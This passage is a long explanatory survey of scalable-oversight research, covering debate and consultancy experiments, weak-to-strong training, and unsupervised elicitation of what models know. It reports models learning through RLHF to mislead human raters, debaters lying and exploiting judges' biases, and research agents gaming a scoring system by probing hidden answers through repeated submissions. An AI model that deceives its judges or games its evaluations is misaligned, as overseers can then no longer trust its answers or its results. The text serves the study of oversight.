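Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they accounted for only 28% of the judgments. Researchers could train on only the confident verdicts, but that would discard most of the data, and probably most of the hard questions.

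Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. In most of them, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its argument, using needless jargon, reasoning fallaciously, or repeatedly returning to a first impression. Each trick helped the true side in some debates and the false side in others, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

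Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The experiment was too small to show whether any individual trick worked. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure may be too high for tricks in general. But a model trained to win might find more effective tricks.

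Only 30% of judges correctly noticed which side was using a trick, and they were less likely than the other judges to vote for that side (48% against 63%). Judges who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Directing judges' attention to evidence might help, although people who look for it may simply be better judges.

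Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the order, because the true side always spoke first in the same two of only four stories, and those mysteries may have been easier. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing, even though both sides could challenge each other's claims.

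### When persuasion becomes the goal

The gap in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy may widen as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with a model as the judge. Selecting more persuasive arguments for both debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. Doing the same for consultants made the judge less accurate.

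A chatbot trained on human ratings is much like a consultant, since nobody argues the other side. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers from models before and after such training, with only a few minutes for each. The training did not make the models correct more often, but it made their wrong answers more convincing, so people approved more of these.

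Researchers instruct a dishonest consultant to deceive, but nobody had told these models to deceive anyone. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the models had improved. Researchers could see the problem only by checking the answers against the hidden ground truth.

Better-informed raters would be harder to mislead, but on some questions even experts know only part of what they need. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes asking specialists only what they can judge from their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

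Many such judgments together can show how accurate a model is. In the simplest case, every question has $K$ options, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones, with each equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the model's answer is wrong, the specialist will rule it out with probability $1/(K-1)$. So if specialists rule out the model's answer on a share $q$ of the questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,q$$

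For example, if each question has four options and specialists rule out the model's answer 10% of the time, the model must be wrong about 30% of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate its accuracy without knowing the correct answer to any question. The paper also uses these judgments to improve an AI system automatically.

The estimate depends on the specialists' knowledge covering the subject evenly. If a model's mistakes tend to be in areas that no specialist knows well, specialists will rarely rule them out, and the model will look more accurate than it is. A patient also can't tell from the overall figure whether the model's diagnosis in their case is wrong.

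### Reaching the truth without an honest model

The experiments with human judges measure whether the judge reaches the truth, which can happen even if the model is dishonest. In a debate, the researchers tell one side to defend a false answer, and the experiment counts as a success if the judge still chooses the true one. Judges did well in the 2023 consultancies with GPT-4 partly because the model was bad at lying.

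A debater may lie even when defending the correct answer. Michael and colleagues describe one who did so because it seemed the best way to win. If a judge picked the correct answer partly because of such a lie, the accuracy score would not show it.

Debate was originally meant to train the models on the judge's verdicts as well as inform the judge. Researchers have begun to test this with models as judges, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Training on human verdicts could have the same problem as training on the labels of the engineer who overlooked timing faults, because even the judges who were right 88% of the time sometimes chose the wrong side.

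## What happens when a weaker model stands in for the people?

Experiments with human supervisors usually take several weeks to set up, whereas a trial with a weaker model as the supervisor takes hours. Researchers have to work out how people who can't do a task should question a model, try the procedure on a few of them, revise it, and then pay many more to spend ten minutes or longer on each question.

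In *artificial sandwiching*, a weaker model replaces the non-experts. It must be unable to do the task alone but capable enough to do what a non-expert would, such as notice that two answers contradict each other. The stronger model also has to mislead it some of the time, as one side does in a debate. In chess, experimenters could have a strong program sometimes recommend a subtly losing move, then see whether a weaker player can still learn from its advice. They would know exactly how often the advice was bad, but a program that misleads at random is not much like one that has learned to please its user.

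Using a weaker model in place of people gives researchers no practice in working with human supervisors, so it is mainly a quick way to discard poor methods before trying the better ones on people.

Another option is to train the stronger model on the weaker one's labels. If the stronger model learns to copy those labels perfectly, it also copies all the mistakes in them and is no more accurate than the weaker model.

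### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind and devised PGR for it. They tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on subjects from science to ethics, with each question reduced to a choice between two answers. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where it had to predict which of two replies a person preferred.

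| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | PGR fell | Closing the gap in several small steps |
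| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stayed low | Extra training on the text of the replies |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every case, which is surprising because the training rewarded them only for matching the supervisor. The researchers' explanation is that a large model can already tell fairly well, for example, whether a film review is favourable. On this account, the labels only have to indicate that the trainers want this judgement rather than one of the many others the model could make about the review.

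One of their tests supports this explanation. A probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate before the model was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels and 78% accurate afterward. Fine-tuning made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though many of the labels were wrong.

In chess, some students with very weak supervisors outperformed those supervisors, giving a positive PGR, but found fewer of the best moves than the same model had found without fine-tuning, so the supervision had made them worse. Large gaps between supervisor and student caused most of these problems, so the researchers tried going through two models of intermediate size, each of which labelled puzzles for the next. This *bootstrapping* improved the largest students' chess, but in early tests it helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

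The students recovered the least of the performance gap on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Training them first to predict the text of the replies, without showing them which reply people preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. But the hidden ground truth in this task was what human raters liked, so even a student with a PGR of 100% would have learned to rate highly any falsehood that the raters liked.

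### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training pulls the student towards the supervisor's answer even when the student has good reason to think it wrong. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for standing by its own answers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to "true" for question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the probability that the weak supervisor gives. Rounding the student's probability to 0 or 1 gives $\hat{f}_t(x)$, where $t$ is the threshold for rounding up. The loss is

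$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far the student's probability is from a target, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own view counts. Training on this loss is the same as training the student towards a single target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat{f}_t(x)$.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 20%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value the researchers used for their largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, where the 1 is the student's 90% rounded up. The student becomes slightly less sure but still judges the statement true. The researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student began by learning only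 from the supervisor.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or was slightly harmful when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. The researchers also set $t$ so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch rounded up to "true". That suited their data, in which half of the statements were true, but nobody would know the right proportion for a set of unanswered questions. This balancing usually had little effect, but it mattered a good deal in a few cases.

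The method reinforces the student model's existing answers. It helps when the student is right more often than the supervisor on the questions where they disagree, but it would reinforce a popular misconception just as readily if the student were confident in it.

Researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI repeated the experiment in 2024 with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 sets of questions that were hard enough to tell the models apart, so the basic effect has held up well. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 sets, which could be due to chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it at about this size, so the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it leaves the largest gains unconfirmed. Other changes, such as having the student relabel its own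 training data, did not reliably help either.

### How many mistakes does the student copy?

Because PGR doesn't show which mistakes a student has copied, Burns and colleagues also compared the students' answers with their supervisors'. After ordinary training, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of the answers they share must be wrong.

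Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though a larger model has more capacity to learn another model's habits, including its bad ones. The confidence loss further reduced agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the hidden ground truth more closely than it matched the labels it had trained on.

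But this may reflect small models' mistakes more than large models' honesty. The researchers tested two ways of making the mistakes easier to copy. In one, they built each supervisor from some of the same internal features that the student used, so the student could in principle reproduce its answers exactly. The students hardly improved on their supervisors. In the other, they added a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

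In that last test the student learned to repeat the supervisor's verdict because that was the easiest way to fit the labels, not because it had lost any knowledge. A model that could predict people as well as these students could read that sentence would be well placed to become a human simulator.

### What the student learns from its supervisor

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports evidence that the supervisor gives the student new knowledge as well as drawing out what the student already knows. The experiment paired four small models with three larger ones on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the untrained student got 75.1% of questions right, the supervisor 79.2%, the student after training 82.5%, and the ceiling model 86.3%. The "weak" supervisor had already trained on the task, so it started out more accurate than its student.

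The researchers then looked at questions that either the supervisor or the ceiling model, but not both, had answered correctly. When only the ceiling model was right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, and it can't have got those answers from the supervisor. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Part of that 42.2% is probably luck, because a second copy of the ceiling model would also correctly answer some questions the first copy got wrong.

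If the supervisor has something to teach, students should gain more from supervisors that make different mistakes. To test this, the researchers needed a measure of similarity that allows for chance, since two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. For two-option questions, a simple version is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

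where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are right 80% and 70% of the time would match in this sense on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of questions. If they actually match on 81%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The paper's own measure also takes account of how confident each model is.

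Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. This weakened to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of it reflects differences in accuracy. The remaining correlation is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't establish a cause.

A student can raise its PGR just by learning facts from its supervisor. Such gains are useful, but they aren't evidence of how it would do on questions beyond the supervisor's understanding. The 71.9% figure is the relevant one for those questions, and it means the students still gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong.

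### Getting close to the ceiling

Several of the best recent results come from choosing which of the supervisor's labels to trust. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this stopped helping once about 70% to 80% of the labels were correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer was right. They then applied this network to other sets of questions and trained the student only on the labels it rated highest.

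When the supervisor got about half of the general-knowledge test questions right, 98% of the labels that passed this filter were correct. The benefit to the student varied. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 73.8% untrained, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% with filtered labels, and 81.2% with correct answers. A Qwen3 model of similar size scored 86.0% with unfiltered labels, 87.1% with filtered labels, and 87.0% with correct answers, so the unfiltered labels had left little room for improvement.

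Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe results like these as "near-lossless", but they measure improvement from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. Their choice is often fairer. The Qwen3 student scored 79.4% before any training and its supervisor only 52.6%, so by the PGR formula the student had already recovered 78% of the gap. In chess, the untrained students scored zero, so the paper's measure gives a higher figure than PGR. The large OLMo2 student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones, a recovery of 76% by the paper's measure. Its supervisor scored 28.5%, so its PGR was only 50%.

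The largest Qwen3 student did better at chess with filtered labels (44.1%) than with correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles (39.9%), so the latter score is not a true "ceiling". When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced their labels with the official answers, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter tended to keep easy puzzles, but easiness alone didn't explain the gain, because easy puzzles with unfiltered labels did not help the largest student. Bootstrapping also worked here: passing filtered labels up through a chain of larger and larger models raised the final score to 48.2%.

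The filter needs correct answers to similar questions, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from exam questions to chess. It may therefore be unreliable in subjects where nobody has checked any answers.

The highest PGR so far came from AI agents that did the research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem at Anthropic. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to learn to judge which of two chatbot replies was better from a supervisor with 0.5 billion. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000.

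One of their methods, which reached 78%, takes the idea behind the confidence loss further. Before training, it works out how likely each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$ is, given the supervisor's label $w$:

$$\Pr(y \mid w, x) \;\propto\; \Pr(w \mid y, x)\,\Pr(y \mid x)$$

The last term is the untrained student's estimate of which reply is better. The term before it describes how reliable the supervisor is on this kind of question, which the method estimates without any correct answers. Suppose the student gives reply B an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, B has a 73% chance of being better, and the student trains on B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, A has a 69% chance of being better.

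The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which would be impossible on questions no one can check. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one uncertain answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many models that differed only in their random seed and kept the one that happened to score highest. In Bowman and colleagues' terms for sandwiching, the outer loop ran without limit. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely low.

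Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new data. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they applied the 78% method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they asked the model for its opinion too crudely. The agents made progress on the problem they were given, but the only reported attempt to use one of their methods on a large commercial model did not work.

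### Weak models as judges

Weak models can also take the judge's place in a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using short stories, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task.

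Carro and colleagues found that debate does little for weak model judges. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Debate can beat consultancy without making the judge more accurate than it was before reading anything. Carro and colleagues tested whether judges improved on their own first answers, which is harder to achieve and more useful for a supervisor to know.

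A judge may also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. If it rejects a faulty proof because the proof is long, it will also reject a long proof that is sound. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most of these experiments record only whether the judge accepted or rejected a solution, not whether it found the actual mistake. To allow a stricter test, they collected long solutions in which experts had either confirmed the reasoning or identified the errors. The problems came from medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban.

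Recchia and colleagues also raise a problem that better judges might not solve. A model's pattern recognition may produce an accurate answer that the model cannot support with an argument. For example, a model might correctly rate one word as the most likely to come next in a document, even though another word is much easier to defend. Training the model to win debates would then teach it to give the defensible answer instead of the accurate one.

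*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used nine models as judges to mark answers by 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same test and the Llama model scored 51%.

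A weak judge will be least able to catch the tested model's mistakes when it would make the same ones itself. Using a judge from another developer is an obvious way to reduce these shared mistakes, but it may work less well as models improve. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

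## Can knowledge be drawn out without human labels?

A model trained by a weak supervisor can copy the mistakes in that supervisor's labels. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by using no labels, which is called *unsupervised elicitation*. This approach relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that true answers help to predict one another. For example, someone who knows that whales are mammals can guess that they breathe air. If a model already represents which statements are true, researchers may be able to find that representation by searching for one that fits these patterns.

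### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They wrote out a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The method uses no information about which version is true. The researchers ran both texts through a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

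The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each one, and did the same for the "No" texts. They hoped the main difference left within each pair would be that one text was true and the other false.

Next they trained a probe to turn the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for that question is

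$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always giving both texts a probability of 0.5, so the second term is large unless the probe gives at least one of them a low probability.

| $p^+$ (cats are mammals) | $p^-$ (cats are not mammals) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
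| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row has the lowest loss but the wrong answer. A probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets every question right, so someone has to decide which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the true group without labels, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

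On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the same models when asked directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to find knowledge that no longer showed in the model's answers. However, the model behaved much the same when the answers at the start were correct, so the unusual prompt may have made it less accurate without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

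### Other features that fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

$$\big(h - h\big)^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

Suppose the question is whether a film review is favourable. A probe that answers "yes" for every review that mentions a dog and "no" for all the others is perfectly consistent and confident, so no probe could achieve a lower loss.

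The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could compute the property. That depends on what stands out most in the activations, so the researchers added distractions to see what the probes would detect. They first ended each film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

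No real dataset looks like that, so the second experiment added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, which asked about the topic of a text, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it didn't include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the probes then gave wrong answers about companies, although they did well on the other topics.

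Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the second experiment, a probe might only have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's sentence. The third experiment is better evidence that a probe can pick up a character's views, but two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers there.

One of those methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA doesn't use the rule about negation, yet it usually agreed with contrast-consistent search and was right 70.1% of the time in the original experiments. Contrast-consistent search therefore seems to get most of its accuracy from pairing the texts and little from its loss.

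A better rule might help, but Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to return. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is likely to be fairly consistent, so stricter consistency rules would exclude arbitrary features like the word "banana" but might not exclude a well-developed false worldview. A human simulator could pass for the same reason. If only a few features resembled truth this closely, researchers could list them and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many. Their experiments don't settle this, since they tested simple rules on models that are now old.

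### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used the other part of the structure of truth. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), has a model label a whole set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the rest. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

$$U = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

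The first term measures how well the model predicts each label after seeing the others, usually in its prompt. $I$ counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could score well by labelling everything "true".

The paper illustrates this with four statements. Two compare honesty with lying, each calling a different one more harmless. The other two do the same for writing correct code and cheating on software tests. To avoid contradictions, a labelling must choose one statement from each pair. Labels that favour honesty and cheating are hard to predict because they don't reflect a single idea. Labels that favour honesty and correct code do, but so do labels that favour lying and cheating. The method chooses honesty and correct code because the model assigns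 those labels a higher probability, given what it has learned about harmlessness.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search goes step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the current labels.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
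4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The number $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when $T$ is 10, but less than a 1% chance when $T$ is 1. The search can therefore move away from a bad set of labels early on, and later it settles on one set.

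Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with copies trained on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on ICM labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% (correct answers) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct answers) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
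| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (one person's judgment per example) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The answer key for the last row was the majority view of four people. The method was better than individual people's labels at predicting what a group would prefer, which is useful but is little evidence that it finds the truth.

A test on blog posts is closer to a case where people can't supply good labels. Given one post by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which was the man's. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. With labels from ICM, the model was right 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels. The researchers also used ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

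The method can draw out only ideas that the model already connects with the task. It did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

### How much did the search contribute?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods came close to these results. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what the task was. A second method had the model label some examples, removed contradictions, and used those labels in the next prompt. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

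These results suggest that the original tasks were fairly easy tests of elicitation. The TruthfulQA task was also flawed, because its rule about contradictions used the answer key to decide which answers had to share a label. A model that could identify one false answer could therefore use the rule to identify several others. On two other tasks, training on about 30,000 correct labels instead of about 2,000 raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less or nothing. The larger set of correct labels probably teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do.

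Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical explanation for the accuracy. During pretraining, the model learns which answers tend to go together, and the search uses that knowledge in place of labels. The theory therefore predicts that the search will succeed when the patterns the model has learned match the truth well.

One of their examples shows how choosing answers together differs from choosing them one at a time. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, also at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. Someone guessing each condiment separately would pick mustard and ketchup, even though mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination. Preferring answers that go together helps when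 the true answers support one another, but it could do harm when misconceptions support one another, as in a homeopath's answers about a dozen remedies.

### Harder tests

Canavan and colleagues built their 2026 tests to include difficulties that earlier tests had left out. Each method could use hard questions without labels, easy questions with correct labels, or both. The researchers hid the labels for a separate test set until they scored the results. They also gave the methods no information about which distractions were present or how many statements were true.

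The unsupervised methods included contrast-consistent search, PCA and the prompting method that needs less compute than ICM and was used in its place. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. All of them used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

**Features that stand out more than truth.** In the first test, the researchers gave the model a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a line to the prompt saying "a professor said the answer is" a certain number, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did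 the most damage because it stood out most to the model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed a way to remove distracting features from the activations, but it hardly helped here.

A second test asked whether real political statements were factually correct. Almost every method, including the probe trained on easy questions, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This is more worrying than the professor result because nobody had added anything to mislead the model and the prompt clearly asked about facts.

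Contrast-consistent search should work poorly when almost all the claims in the training set are correct or almost all are incorrect, as may happen in real use. If every claim is correct, all the texts that call their claim true are right, and all the texts that call it false are wrong. Subtracting the average of each of these two groups then removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

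On maths solutions, the probes got worse when every training example was correct. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual, or better, when every example was incorrect. In a more realistic test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The scoring is the same as in Anthropic's experiment on admitting lies, so guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, every method that learned from them scored 0.75 or less.

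The probe trained on easy questions didn't use those sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The smaller model's activations held more information than this probe extracted, since contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with balanced data.

Such probes also transferred unevenly in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model had the information, but the probe trained on the easier statements failed to detect it. The study tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to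 the first probe's low score.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It proposes that models have several representations of truth, some specific to one kind of statement and others general. A probe trained on one kind of statement may find a specific representation, and training on many kinds makes it more likely to find a general one.

**Questions without a definite answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to the political claims. To measure this, the researchers calculated

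$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores for maths and politics. If the maths scores are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and every political claim gets 0, the result is 100%. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method got less than 60%, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had only learned to separate maths from politics, which is probably partly due to the artificial mixture of the two, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompting method's failure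 is harder to excuse, because a user would see political opinions presented as confidently as maths answers.

### Combining the methods

Unsupervised methods and labeled easy questions have different weaknesses, so Canavan and colleagues combined them. In one version, they trained a probe on the contrast-consistent loss for hard questions and on correct labels for easy ones. In another, they collected 128 or 256 candidate probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy questions. They also tried weighting the candidates by how closely their predictions matched, without using any labels.

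Some of these combinations helped. Combining many PCA probes was the only approach whose answers tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on the political statements. But the same approach failed on a set of online comments. The prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, and the answers tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. No method did well on all the tests.

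Labels on easy questions can rule out a candidate that tracks political leaning if it gets those questions wrong. But they can't separate two candidates that agree on every easy question, as with the reporter in the vault.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods can fail without anyone noticing. Developers would most want to use them where no correct labels exist, for example to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. In those cases, a method that had learned to track a feature other than truth would still produce confident, consistent answers. Its loss wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a probe for "Banana" can have as low a loss as a probe for truth.

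Shrivastava and colleagues ran into this kind of failure when they tried to reproduce ICM. When the task was to choose the better reply, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. They could detect the drop only because they had the correct answers.

Developers therefore need to test a method on questions with known but withheld answers before relying on it where no answers are available. The test questions need to share the difficulties of the real task. Canavan and colleagues offer their datasets for this purpose but caution that real tasks may bring problems nobody anticipated. They also did not test models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know.

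## What do models trained to give false answers show?

When a model gives a false answer to a question its supervisors can't check, researchers first have to work out whether it had learned the correct answer. They can remove most of this doubt by creating the failure on purpose. They take a model that has learned the correct answer, train it to give a different one, and test whether some method can recover the correct one. If the method fails, they can't blame missing knowledge. Restricting a supervisor's knowledge makes the model's answers harder for the supervisor to check, but it doesn't determine whether the model will answer truthfully.

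### Bob and Alice

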